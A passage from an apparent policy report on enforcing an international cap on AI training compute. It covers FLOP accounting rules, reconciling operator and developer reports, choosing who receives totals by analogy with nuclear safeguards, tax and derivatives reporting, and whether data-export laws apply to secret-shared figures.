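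More than 40 countries report locational figures, and about 30 report consolidated ones. If a bank's home country doesn't take part in the consolidated statistics, the host country can report the bank's local offices. This is the same kind of fallback as the one for B, but in the opposite direction.

The BIS mostly needs totals for whole banking systems, but enforcing a compute cap requires a separate subtotal for each training run, which is much harder to keep confidential.

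### Turning chip-hours into FLOP

The European Commission gives developers a formula that operators could also use:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the fraction of that speed it achieves. The 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in the earlier example could be a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second at 40% utilization.

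The operator's records may not show utilization (U), which Erben and colleagues put between 20% and 60% for most language-model training. If the site in C ran at 40% and its operator reported the peak instead, its 30 units would become 75. An agreement could tell every operator to assume 40%, but then a site that ran at 60% would report a third too little. If C's site were the one running at 60%, it would report 20 units instead of 30, and the total would be 95.

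H depends on the number format. Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving typically doubles the operations they can do per second. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format, and so do Erben and colleagues, who reason that a model trained in a longer format is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations in a shorter format.

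A developer can easily apply this rule, but an operator may not know which format its customer used. If the operator in C assumed 16 bits and the developer used 8, the report would give 15 units instead of 30. When jobs in several formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the shortest format, which may overcount but won't undercount. An operator that can't see the format could do the same.

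Total Processing Performance, a measure from US export controls, mostly avoids the problem. It multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, so the doubling cancels out. Epoch AI uses it to compare performance per dollar. It is less suitable for compute reports because the result is not in FLOP, the unit the laws use for their thresholds.

Erben and colleagues would require developers to report two estimates, one based on hardware and one based on the model's size and training data. In 23 comparisons, the two differed by an average factor of 1.4. The study's main text combines them using the geometric mean, while its annex recommends the harmonic mean. Suppose the hardware method gives 105 units and the other gives 75. The geometric mean is about 89 and the harmonic mean 87.5, so either would bring the run under the cap. Averaging makes sense for the thresholds Erben and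 colleagues had in mind, which are a factor of ten apart. For a cap, it would be safer to use the higher estimate, or at least to investigate the difference.

### Converting between chips

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, start from chip-hours instead. They propose that companies disclose how they divide their computers between research, customers and other uses. A company would log the hours by chip type, convert them into a common unit such as the H100-equivalent, and publish its conversion ratios. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* already uses this unit to add up chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and puts the world's cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

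At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, C's 30 units take about 21 million H100-hours. If C's chips were half as fast, the same work would take 42 million hours, which C would multiply by 0.5 to convert to H100-hours. If A and C disagreed about the ratio and C used 0.4 instead, its figure would fall to 24 units and the total to 99, so whether the developer broke the agreement would depend on the ratio used.

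The BIS has a similar problem with currencies. Central banks report in dollars but also break the figures down by currency, so the BIS can separate a change in lending from a change in exchange rates. Compute reports could likewise keep the original chip-hours for each type of chip. If the governments later corrected a ratio, they could recalculate the total without asking the operators for new reports.

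Chips can be compared on more than peak speed. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that some accelerators do more computation per unit of data with each FLOP, so comparing their speeds means comparing different units of work. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips on memory and communication as well as speed, but for running finished models rather than training them. Slow memory or a poor network is less of a problem for a cap in FLOP, because it already lowers the utilization in the Commission's formula. A ratio based only on peak speed leaves out this effect, so it would overstate the work of a badly connected cluster.

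For sites with several types of chip, the Commission allows an average of their peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. The average is accurate if all the chips run for the same time at the same utilization. If the fast chips were used for only half the run, the average would overstate the compute. Calculating each type separately and adding the results avoids this.

### The reporting period

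Training a frontier model usually takes two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues, so most runs would continue past the end of a calendar quarter. If the run in the example used 60 units in one quarter and 45 in the next, neither quarterly total would exceed the cap. The receiver therefore has to carry the run's total forward until the run ends.

Each report should also cover only the work since the last one. Suppose B's site did 20 units in the first quarter and 15 in the second. If B's second report gave the running total of 35, a receiver that added the two reports would get 55 instead of 35. Dean and Larsen suggest disclosures every two weeks, for example, which would reveal a breach sooner but create many more chances for this mistake.

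### Which work counts toward a model

The final training run uses only part of the compute behind a model. Suppose the developer in the example also used 20 units on failed experiments, 60 to train a larger "teacher" model, and 10 to have the teacher write private training text for the final model. Four published rules would each give a different total.

Erben and colleagues count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. They illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on it took only about 10^11. Generating the games counts because they depended on the program's current state. The teacher's text in the example doesn't count, because other models could use it too.

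The Commission's rule is somewhat broader. It includes generating synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, even the samples the developer discards. It leaves out failed experiments, safety evaluations and training a teacher model.

In the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre instead starts with a model's output and traces back every earlier computation that could have changed it. He calls these computations a compute causal graph, and the model's training compute is everything in the graph that went into making the model. The tracing stops where a person has significantly changed the input. The graph therefore includes the compute used to train a teacher model as well as to generate its text. Trials that people reject don't count, but this exemption doesn't seem to apply if an AI agent chooses which trials to keep.

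In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting everything a project used, including failed experiments. They argue that any narrower rule encourages developers to move work into the exempt categories. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million without counting the cost of training its teacher model. They would exempt free, open resources from other developers and work that only reduces risks to society. The developer would have to justify each exemption in an itemized report that others can audit.

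| Rule | Final run | Teacher's text | Teacher's training | Failed experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | 105 | – | – | – | 105 |
| European Commission | 105 | 10 | – | – | 115 |
| Aguirre | 105 | 10 | 60 | – | 175 |
| Casper and colleagues | 105 | 10 | 60 | 20 | 195 |

The broadest rule best matches what operators can see, because their records cover everything a customer's chips did, and a failed experiment looks much like a successful one. Under the narrower rules, the developer has to tell the operator which jobs to leave out, so the operator's count is no longer independent. The broad rule also has a problem: an experiment may help several models, and someone has to decide which one it belongs to.

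Broad rules can also double count in another way. If the teacher's text went into two models, Aguirre's rule would add the teacher's 60 units to both. That is correct for checking each model against a cap, but adding the two models together for a national total would count the teacher twice. Dean and Larsen avoid this by counting each chip-hour once, under the company and period in which it occurred. They group experiments, data generation and training into one category of work that improves capabilities. Their method doesn't produce a total for each model, so it isn't enough by itself to enforce a cap on individual models.

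Combining separately trained models creates another loophole, especially across borders. Suppose the developer trains three models of 40, 35 and 30 units, one in each country, and combines them into a mixture of experts, a model that sends each input to only some of its parts. By default, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, or 40 units. They acknowledge that developers could use this to hide compute, but see no evidence yet that it would become common. The Commission would count the compute behind all the combined parts, or 105 units. A cross-border cap should follow the Commission, because separate models can be trained without a fast connection between the countries.

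### Identifying the developer and the run

The receiver also has to know which reports belong together. A developer might rent chips in C through a subsidiary or a partner with a different name. Casper and colleagues would therefore treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. The financial system already identifies companies with the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that governments introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. Its records can also show a company's parent.

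Each training run needs its own number. The developer could register the run before it starts and give the number to every operator, who would put it on each report. A dishonest developer might register one run as two, so whoever receives the reports would still have to look for signs that the two were connected, such as heavy data traffic between the sites.

The report should also give the number of any earlier model the new one was built from. Suppose a developer in A trains a model with 90 units, and an unrelated company in C trains it further with 25. Under the European Commission's rules, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. A third is 30 units here, so the company in C isn't covered. Neither company has used more than 100 units, but the finished model took 115 in total. Aguirre's definition includes the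 original model's compute in the total, which a receiver could calculate only if the reports were linked.

### Matching two reports of the same work

Nuclear safeguards offer a way to compare reports from both sides of a transfer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert uranium or plutonium to make them. Its standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, requires a country to report changes in its stock within 30 days after the end of the month. When one country ships uranium to another, the sender reports a decrease and the recipient reports an increase. The IAEA then matches the two reports, batch by batch.

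If the shipper states 100 kilograms and the receiver measures 99.8, the shipper/receiver difference is 0.2 kilograms. Small differences are normal because measurements are imperfect, but a large one needs an explanation. A shipment with no matching receipt is also a warning sign.

The agreement also prevents gaps in responsibility. The sending country remains responsible for the material until the receiving country takes over, which must happen by the time the material arrives. The two countries agree on the exact point, and a country doesn't become responsible just because the material passes through it. A compute agreement would need a similar rule for a data center that changes hands during a run.

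INFCIRC/153 includes a formula for converting nuclear material into "effective kilograms". One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, while uranium enriched to at least 1% counts as its weight in kilograms times the square of its enrichment, so 100 kilograms at 5% enrichment count as 0.25 effective kilograms. Because the formula is in the agreement, countries can't choose their own ratios. Chips change much faster than uranium, so a compute agreement would probably need a list of conversion ratios that a technical committee could update.

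For compute, the operator would correspond to the sender and the developer to the recipient, with both reporting the same run at the same site. If the operators reported 40, 35 and 30 but the developer reported 40, 35 and 20, the receiver of the reports would know to ask about the site in C. This check requires the developer to report each site separately.

Any tolerance for disagreement creates the same problem as the EU's 30% margin. Even with a 10% tolerance at each site, the developer could report a total of 94.5 and every site would pass. The receiver should therefore use the higher figure for each site when comparing the total with the cap, even if the two reports are close enough to match.

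Compute is harder to check than uranium because an IAEA inspector can measure uranium again, while a finished training run leaves mainly logs and power records. If the developer copies its figures from the operator's logs, the two reports will match even if the logs are wrong.

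## Who should receive the total

Once the governments have matched their reports, someone has to be told that the run used 105 units. Whoever receives that total can help enforce the cap, but may also be able to work out how much of the run a rival's data centers did, or conceal a breach. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of possible recipients for compute totals. Tax authorities, financial regulators and nuclear inspectors have faced the same choice with other confidential figures, and some of their rules worked much better than others.

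### What a total reveals

If every host state receives the total, B can subtract its own 35 from 105 and learn that A and C used 70 units between them. If the sum covered only two countries, each would learn the other's exact figure.

A total from three countries can still reveal one country's figure. A company from A runs the site in B, so A may already know B's 35 as well as its own 40. A can then subtract both from the total to get C's 30. Two allies that share their figures can work out the third country's figure in the same way. C's figure stays hidden from A only if the total includes at least one other figure that A doesn't know.

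A rough estimate of C's compute would also help B work out A's. If satellite pictures showed B that the site in C could have done at most 32 units, B would know that A did at least 38.

Frequent totals reveal more about individual countries. Suppose the governments get a running total every two weeks, and the sites in countries A and B are offline for one of those periods. Any increase during that period must come from country C.

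A yes-or-no answer reveals less than the total. If B learns only that the run exceeded 100 units, it knows that A and C used more than 65, which could mean 66 or 600. But a government that can repeat the question with different limits can find the total. Ten questions are enough for any whole number from 0 to 1,023, because each answer can halve the remaining possibilities. B could also cheat by changing its own figure. If the answer was yes when B entered 31 but no when it entered 30, B would know that A and C used exactly 70. The agreement would have to fix the limit in advance and stop anyone from rerunning the test with a new figure.

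The table compares five possible receivers from B's point of view.

| Receiver | What B learns | Who could hold the result back | Who would probably object |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's state | Whatever A passes on | A | C, if it is A's rival |
| Every host state | 105, so A and C used 70 | No single receiver | Any state whose figure the others can work out |
| A regional body | Whatever the body tells its members | The body, or members who block it | States without regional partners |
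| An international agency | Whatever the agency reports | The agency's leadership or board | States that expect rivals to influence the agency |
| All parties, yes or no only | A and C used more than 65 | No single receiver | States that want to know the size of a breach |

### The developer's state

In the simplest design, B and C send their figures to A. A adds its own, checks the sum against the developer's count, and tells the others the result. A has the most power over the developer, since it can fine the company or order it to stop. But it may also be the government least willing to use that power, especially if the company is a national champion.

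A could tell the others that the total was 98. B and C couldn't disprove this even by comparing their figures, because 98 would be the correct total if A's site had done 33 units instead of 40.

International tax reporting works roughly this way. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, wrote the rules and explains them in *BEPS Action 13 on Country-by-Country Reporting* (2017). A multinational group with at least €750 million in annual revenue files a report with the tax authority in its parent company's country. The report shows where the group earns its income, pays its taxes and does its business. The tax authority then sends the report to its counterparts in other countries where the group operates. They get the whole breakdown, as if A sent B and C the 40, the 35 and the 30.

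The receiving countries may use the reports to assess the risk of tax avoidance and, where appropriate, for economic statistics. They can ask follow-up questions in an audit, but they can't calculate a company's tax by applying a formula to the reported figures. If a tax authority does this anyway, its government must promptly concede the point when the two countries discuss the case. Governments must also disclose misuse, and other governments can suspend the exchange after consulting them.

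Many governments have accepted these terms. The tax news site Regfollower (2024) reports that the OECD's seventh annual review covered 138 jurisdictions and examined, among other things, how they keep the reports confidential and control their use.

The system works less well for a country that has no agreement with the parent company's country. The OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting Implementation Package* (2015) includes a model law that lets a country demand the report from a local subsidiary as a backup. But Tax Justice Network (2017), a campaign group, objected that the conditions were too narrow. One condition is that the two countries have a general agreement to exchange tax information but have not put a second agreement into effect for these reports, so a country without the general agreement can't use that route. Tax Research UK's *OECD fails to deliver country-by-country reporting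 as required by the G8* (2015) made a similar complaint, noting that many developing countries had none of the three kinds of treaty that the exchange relies on.

C could have the same problem. More than a quarter of the run took place on its territory, but if it had no agreement with A, it would never receive the total. A compute agreement could let C demand the developer's full report if A didn't send the total within, say, 30 days. Even if the developer has no office in C, C could forbid its operators to rent chips to a developer that refused.

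The tax timetable would be far too slow for compute. Companies have 12 months after the end of their fiscal year to file, and by then a developer could have finished a training run and released the model. The right to suspend the exchange is also riskier for compute than for tax. A could accuse C of misusing an earlier total and cut C off just as the developer approached the cap.

Governments that rent computers themselves might also object. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight through cloud companies could affect American firms' ability to sell to foreign public-sector customers. If A were the United States, a foreign defense ministry might not want an American operator to report the ministry's training runs to Washington.

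### Every host state

A can't hide the result if B and C receive it at the same time. If the governments used shares, the computing parties would send their results to all three host states, and each state would calculate the total itself. B and C could then order the operators on their territory to stop the work without waiting for A. Any of the three states could still block the total by refusing to submit its figure, but the others would notice.

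This design would probably suit allies, who may not mind if the others can work out their figures, but C would mind if A were a rival. The agreement could withhold any total from fewer than three countries, but the developer could then avoid the cap by using 60 units of compute in A and 45 in B. D, where the developer sells the model, would not receive the total unless the agreement also included countries without a site.

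Financial regulators found direct sharing difficult even between friendly countries. In 2009, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies agreed that all over-the-counter derivatives, which are financial contracts two parties make directly instead of on an exchange, should be reported to databases called trade repositories. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, reported that 25 repositories in 11 jurisdictions were operating or planned by September 2014 (FSB 2014). To see the whole market, a regulator had to combine data from many of them.

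The FSB's consultation paper, FSB's *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014), described three ways to do this:

- A central database would copy the data from every repository, remove duplicates, hide names where necessary, and show each regulator what it was entitled to see.
- A central index would record where the data was. The data would stay in the repositories until a regulator needed it, and the central system would keep only temporary copies.
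- Each regulator would collect raw data from the repositories and add it up itself.

The final study called the first two options "highly preferable" to the third, which was the only one available at the time. Under the third option, no regulator had access to every repository, and each had to find the duplicates on its own. There was also no intermediary to remove firms' names before passing on their figures.

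The three host states in the compute example could avoid some of these problems because they would need one number per site instead of records of many trades, and the shares would hide the individual figures without a central database. But they would still have to get access to each other's data, or at least to the total, and American law shows how easily that can fail.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 let foreign regulators and several American ones request data from US repositories if they promised to keep it confidential and to indemnify the repository and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, against any legal costs arising from the data they received. The CFTC acknowledged in *Amendments to the Swap Data Access Provisions of Part 49* (2018) that some countries' laws prohibited such an indemnity. It had made exceptions for regulators that also supervised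 the repository, but no other authority had ever signed an agreement under the rule.

Congress repealed the indemnity requirement on December 4, 2015, but the CFTC didn't publish its new rules until June 2018, and they took effect that August. The delay mattered to Canada because all the repositories it relied on were in the United States, according to the FSB's *Trade reporting legal barriers* (2018). Canadian authorities had needed to meet the American requirement to see trades that weren't reportable in Canada.

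The European Union had a similar problem. A country with its own repository needed both a memorandum with the EU's markets regulator and a full international agreement to get direct access. The FSB found that no country had applied on those terms, and the European Commission proposed dropping the requirement for an international agreement in 2017. China had no legal framework for foreign access, although its central bank had signed a data-sharing memorandum with Hong Kong's monetary authority.

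Even where the law allowed access, regulators rarely used it. In the FSB's 2018 survey, only a minority of the repositories that permitted foreign access had provided it directly, and some had never received a request.

A compute agreement should therefore avoid conditions that some members can't legally meet. Before it takes effect, each government could confirm in writing that its agency is allowed to accept the terms. The members could then test the process by adding up invented figures and checking that everyone receives the total.

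### A regional body

Suppose A and B belong to a regional organization and C doesn't. The operators in A and B would report to the organization, which would add 40 and 35 and pass on 75 to be combined with C's 30. Outsiders would not see how A and B had split the work. C would gain no privacy, because anyone who knew the 75 and the total could work out C's figure. The organization could act on a breach only if its members had given it power over operators or developers.

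Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, shows how strong a regional body can be. The European Commission runs its nuclear safeguards for all the member states. Companies must give the Commission information about their nuclear facilities and material. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, the Commission can send inspectors anywhere in the EU, with access to all relevant places, data and people. It can punish violations with anything from a published warning to the withdrawal of the nuclear material. The latest rules, *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974*, date from May 2025.

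A compute body with these powers would get B's figure of 35 units directly from the operator, so B's government couldn't change it to 25. The body could also order the site to stop.

However, the IAEA verifies Euratom's findings under its *1973 Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands* (1973), which Euratom also signed. The IAEA takes account of how well Euratom's system works and tries not to duplicate its work, but it must also make its own measurements. The member states had insisted that international inspections leave Euratom's existing rights and obligations intact.

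Argentina and Brazil set up a smaller body in 1991, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). The two countries' ambassadors to the United Nations describe it in *Observer status for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control* (Tropepi and Danese, 2025). Each government appoints two of the four members of its governing commission, and an official from each country leads every technical section. Each country also supplies about 50 inspectors, who visit the other country's sites. Together they carry out more than 100 inspections a year at 76 sites. The ambassadors were asking the UN to give ABACC observer status, so their account is favorable, but the system has lasted for more than 30 years.

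Unlike Euratom, ABACC gets its accounting data from the national authorities, then processes it and sends it to the IAEA. Its commission must report any irregularities to the two governments, one of which may be responsible for them. If only ABACC received the data, the two governments might agree not to disclose a problem.

The IAEA's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, which ABACC also signed, reduces this risk. According to NTI, the agreement makes the IAEA responsible for full safeguards in both countries, and the IAEA would refer a violation to the UN Security Council.

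Cross-inspection is probably the most useful part of this model for compute, because two rivals may distrust any neutral inspector but each trusts its own. An inspector from A could read the operator's records in C, and an inspector from C could do the same in A, though both countries would have to accept a rival's staff inside their data centers.

Euratom and ABACC, the two regional bodies, do not hide national figures from the IAEA, which receives the underlying accounts. A regional body also needs members willing to work together. The EU could act as the regional body for its members, since the Commission already receives developers' compute figures. The United States and China share no regional body with inspection powers like those of Euratom or ABACC, so their reports would have to be combined somewhere else.

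### An international agency

An international agency could receive every host state's report, add up the figures and compare the total with the cap. If it could read the reports, it would also know how much computation each site had done and could match the operators' figures with the developer's. If it received only shares, it would learn just the total. In both cases, B and C would depend on the agency instead of A to tell them about a breach.

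The IAEA's agreement with the Euratom countries shows how to keep such an agency from becoming a source of intelligence. The IAEA can't pass the information it collects to any state. It can give specific details to its board and to employees who need them, but only as far as its safeguards work requires. Government representatives sit on the board, so some states may still learn more than others.

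The IAEA can publish a summary only if its board decides to and the states concerned, or Euratom, agree. The same rule in a compute agreement would let A block publication of the total of 105. The agreement could protect national figures this way but still require the agency to tell all members about a breach, whether or not A consents.

Telling the members may be all the agency can do. It would have no police to send to a data center. If it followed the IAEA's example and reported violations to the Security Council, the United States or China could veto any measures against itself. A country that broke the cap would have more to fear from the other members.

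*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would check whether countries properly regulate frontier AI. A separate agreement would bar countries without the agency's approval from importing the best chips. The agency would mainly monitor national regulators, so it would need an extra duty to add up the compute used in runs that cross borders. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or even decades to build.

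A country like Malaysia, which imports its AI chips, would have good reason to cooperate with this agency. The threat is weaker against a country that can make its own, and Chinese companies are already shifting some of their spending to domestic chips. Rivals would also worry about who worked at the agency. The IAEA needs consent from Euratom and the member states for the inspectors it sends, but its board can step in if repeated refusals hold up inspections. A compute agency would need a similar rule, or A could block inspections by rejecting every inspector.

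Some treaty drafts name a particular body as the receiver, but they still have to settle who can see its files.

### A yes or no for everyone

The computing parties could compare the hidden sum with the cap and send every member the same one-word answer instead of the total. This takes more work than addition, because the parties have to compare numbers that none of them can see. In the example, all three host states would learn at the same time that the developer had used more than 100 units. D could receive the answer too.

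None of the receivers could hide a yes, but none would know how serious it was. A yes could come from a run of 101 units, which might be a measurement error, or from a run of 500, which could hardly be one. The governments could order the developer to stop as a precaution, but they would need more information to decide on a penalty.

They learn even less from a no. It could mean that the run used 12 units or 99, or that the reports were a little too low. Setting the threshold at 90 units would allow for small errors, but it would also flag some legal runs. The lower threshold would be sensible if a yes only led to questions, but much harder to defend if a yes led straight to a fine.

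The closest published idea that Belfield describes works on individual chips. An auditor would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was doing. This could help find missing reports, but it would not show whether a run had passed a cap, which requires adding up work from many chips over several months.

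A yes-or-no answer is probably the best starting point for rival governments, because it doesn't require them to trust one another with totals. If the answer is yes, though, someone must then be able to see the reports behind it.

### What a rule on receipt must fix

Whichever design the governments choose, they need rules for what recipients can do with the total. The CFTC published a model agreement for regulators that want data from American repositories, and much of it would also apply to compute reports.

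Under the model agreement, a regulator may request only data that falls within its legal responsibilities. It must keep the data separate from its other files and limit access to staff who need it. Those staff can't use it for trading or any other commercial purpose. A compute agreement could let receivers use the data only to enforce the cap, and C would probably want it to specifically rule out use for export controls. Otherwise, A might use C's 30 units as a reason to restrict C's chip supply.

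Such a promise would be hard to enforce. If a tax authority misuses a report, it has to send the company a bill, which the company can challenge, but a government that tightens its export controls doesn't have to disclose what information prompted the change. If A and C are rivals, C is safer when A never learns the figure.

The rule on onward sharing should be strict, because a figure that is harmless in one government's hands may be the last one another government needs to complete a calculation. The CFTC's model agreement bans disclosure except in certain legal proceedings. If a court or another authority demands the data, the regulator must notify the CFTC and try to protect the data. The regulator can publish combined figures only if nobody could use them to identify a firm's business. A three-country compute total would often fail that test, since anyone who knew two of the countries'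 figures could work out the third.

The model agreement requires regulators to destroy data promptly once they no longer need it, and to confirm this if the CFTC asks. Receivers of compute totals, however, would need to keep some figures for years, because another developer might later build on the model. A compute-reporting agreement could let them keep the final total but require them to delete the site reports once the period for disputes had ended. Operators could keep the originals in their own country in case someone reopened the matter.

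Members should also remain bound to secrecy after they leave. Either side can end the CFTC's model agreement with 30 days' notice, but the data stays confidential afterward. Without a similar clause, C could leave the compute agreement and publish everything it had learned about A and B.

The CFTC can cut off a regulator that breaks the rules. In a compute agreement, no single state should have that power, for the same reason that A shouldn't be able to suspend the exchange on its own. The other members could vote on whether to cut off the accused state, which could keep receiving yes-or-no answers in the meantime.

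The last rule concerns who may ask for the reports behind a total. Letting any member ask at any time would make the secrecy pointless, because A could request C's figures every month. But if nobody could ask, the governments could not check a yes answer or find out which site had made a mistake. A reasonable rule would allow a request when the answer is yes, or when the developer's count and the operators' counts differ by more than an agreed margin. An agency or an agreed number of members would have to approve each request, and they could also hold the decryption keys jointly.

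The reports might not have to leave the country. Under the 1973 agreement, Euratom can ask the IAEA to examine especially sensitive design information on Euratom's premises. The documents stay there, and Euratom must keep them available in case the inspectors want to look again. C could offer the same arrangement for its operator's records. The inspectors could check the figure of 30 units for C and report only whether it was right.

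## Data-localization and secrecy laws applied to exported shares

Even if C's operator keeps its records at home, some data has to cross a border before anyone can add up the run's compute. In the earlier example, the authority in A split its figure of 40 into the shares 712, 250 and 78 and sent each one to a different computing party. If party 1 is abroad, the share 712 leaves A. Many countries have laws that keep certain data at home, stop companies from giving it to foreign authorities, or make it a state secret. No court or regulator is known to have decided whether these laws apply to a share of a compute figure. Lawyers would have to argue from definitions, rules on other kinds of data, and one recent privacy case.

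### Whether a share is still the figure

The authority in A picked 712 at random, without using the 40, so on its own 712 doesn't represent any fact about A. This matters because laws usually define data in terms of information. The EU's Data Act defines data as a digital representation of acts, facts or information, and China's Data Security Law defines it as any record of information.

But A also sends out 250 and 78, and anyone who gets all three numbers can recover the 40. A company that tore up a secret contract and mailed the pieces to three foreign addresses could hardly claim that the contract had stayed at home. The comparison is slightly unfair because a scrap of paper still has words on it, while a single share reveals nothing about the 40, but in both cases a complete set of pieces would be abroad.

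It makes more sense for a law to consider how much of the whole set of shares leaves the country than to protect only the shares calculated from the figure. Under the narrower rule, 78 would need a permit because A calculated it from the 40, and 712 wouldn't, even though A could have drawn 78 at random and calculated 712 instead. If one computing party is in A and keeps its share there, the foreign parties can't recover the figure even if they all collude, as long as every share is needed. In a scheme where any two of three shares are enough, the two foreign parties could recover the figure.

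An encrypted figure is less clearly harmless than a share, because anyone with the key can recover the whole figure from it. Someone could store it for years and read it once the key is stolen or the cipher is broken. For data that has to stay secret for a long time, Fabianek and colleagues recommend forms of secure multiparty computation whose security doesn't depend on limits to an attacker's computing power. Still, governments already treat encrypted data differently from readable data. The United States, for example, sends classified messages over ordinary networks once approved equipment has encrypted them.

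The closest thing to official guidance on shares comes from the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Its *What is secure-multiparty computation (SMPC) and what does it do?* presents the method as a way to meet two legal duties, keeping data secure and sharing no more than necessary, which suggests the law still applies to the process as a whole. The ICO also tells organizations to consider whether the parties might collude, and to assess the result separately because the method doesn't protect it. The guidance doesn't settle whether sending one share abroad counts as sending the data.

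### What a privacy case suggests

A compute report contains a company's name, a site, a run number and a quantity of FLOP. None of these is personal data, and the operator can leave out the name of the employee who prepared the report, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and similar privacy laws mostly don't apply. Privacy cases are still relevant because judges have considered disguised data most carefully in them.

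The best-known recent case concerns the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the SRB asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte. The SRB had pseudonymized the comments, so Deloitte couldn't link them to people without extra information. Some commenters complained that the SRB hadn't told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed.

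In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that pseudonymized data is not always personal data for everyone. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) had sent pseudonymized comments to Deloitte. If Deloitte couldn't identify the commenters, the comments might not be personal data in its hands. But the SRB's duty to inform people applied before the transfer, so the court judged that duty from the point of view of the SRB, which knew who the commenters were.

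Party 1 is in roughly Deloitte's position, and the authority in A is in the SRB's. Party 1 sees 712 only as a number, while the authority knows it is one of three shares that together stand for 40. A duty to get permission before exporting data falls on the sender, so a court could follow the judgment and decide that A needs permission. However, the SRB's duty was meant to keep the commenters informed, while an export rule is meant to keep information from foreigners. The recipient's point of view therefore fits export rules better, although no court has extended the judgment to them or to data about companies.

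According to Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers*, the test for a recipient is whether it could identify people by means it is reasonably likely to use. Party 1 could do this only by getting the other two shares. That is unlikely if the other computing parties are independent institutions in rival countries, but much more likely if one government can order all three to hand over their shares. A's lawyers would therefore need to know who can give orders to the computing parties, as well as how the mathematics works.

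The EU may soon write some of this into law. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) includes a draft GDPR article on pseudonymization, with a paragraph about passing data on to someone who can identify the people in it. The equivalent problem for compute would arise if a computing party forwarded its shares to an institution that already had the others.

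### The European Union

Article 32 of the EU Data Act restricts foreign governments' access to non-personal data held in the EU. It applies to providers of data processing services, such as cloud companies, so it would cover an operator that rents chips to a developer. The act has applied since September 2025, and Germany's parliament has adopted a law to implement it, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026).

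Suppose C is an EU member and A's government orders the operator in C to hand over its figure of 30. The order has legal force in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement with the EU or with C. Without an agreement, if complying might break EU or national law, the operator can hand over the data only if A's legal system requires such orders to give reasons and be specific, for example by referring to a suspected violation. A court in A must also be able to review the operator's objections and take its interests under EU law into account.

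A standing order to report every training run would probably have trouble meeting these conditions, since it isn't based on a particular suspicion. The procedure is also slow. If the operator thinks the request may affect national security or defense, it must ask a national authority for an opinion, and it may refuse the request if no answer comes within a month. With reports due every two weeks, two more would be due before the authority's deadline to answer about the first.

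Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms in *International governmental access to data* that Article 32 does not restrict exchanges between companies. An operator could therefore send a share to a private computing party abroad without triggering the article, at least if no foreign government had ordered it to. A court might disagree if the computing party was working for a foreign government.

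Two other parts of the Data Act seem to favor shares. An operator complying with a foreign request must provide only the minimum amount of data permissible, and a share reveals less than any readable figure. Recital 102, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, lists encryption among the ways to prevent unlawful access by foreign governments. This implies that a foreign government holding only encrypted data doesn't have access to it, but the act does not state this.

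The EU's other relevant law is *Regulation (EU) 2018/1807* (EUR-Lex, 2018), on the free flow of non-personal data. Article 4 forbids member states to require that such data stay on their territory, unless they can justify the requirement on grounds of public security. If A and B were both members, A normally couldn't insist that its operators' reports stay in A. The rule covers only movement within the EU, so it gives nobody a right to send a share to the United States or China. The Swedish government page *Data localisation requirements* (verksamt.se) reports that Sweden's authorities have heard of no new localization requirements since the regulation took effect in 2019.

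The Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify EU technology law, would repeal the regulation, and the Council's June draft moves the ban into the Data Act as Article 32h. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*) but still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. In early October, the groups in Parliament were still far apart (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*).

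### China

China's rules are stricter because they apply to ordinary companies as well as cloud providers and require approval in advance. Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. The Cyber Policy Portal has an English translation. Violations can bring a fine of up to 5 million yuan, according to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021).

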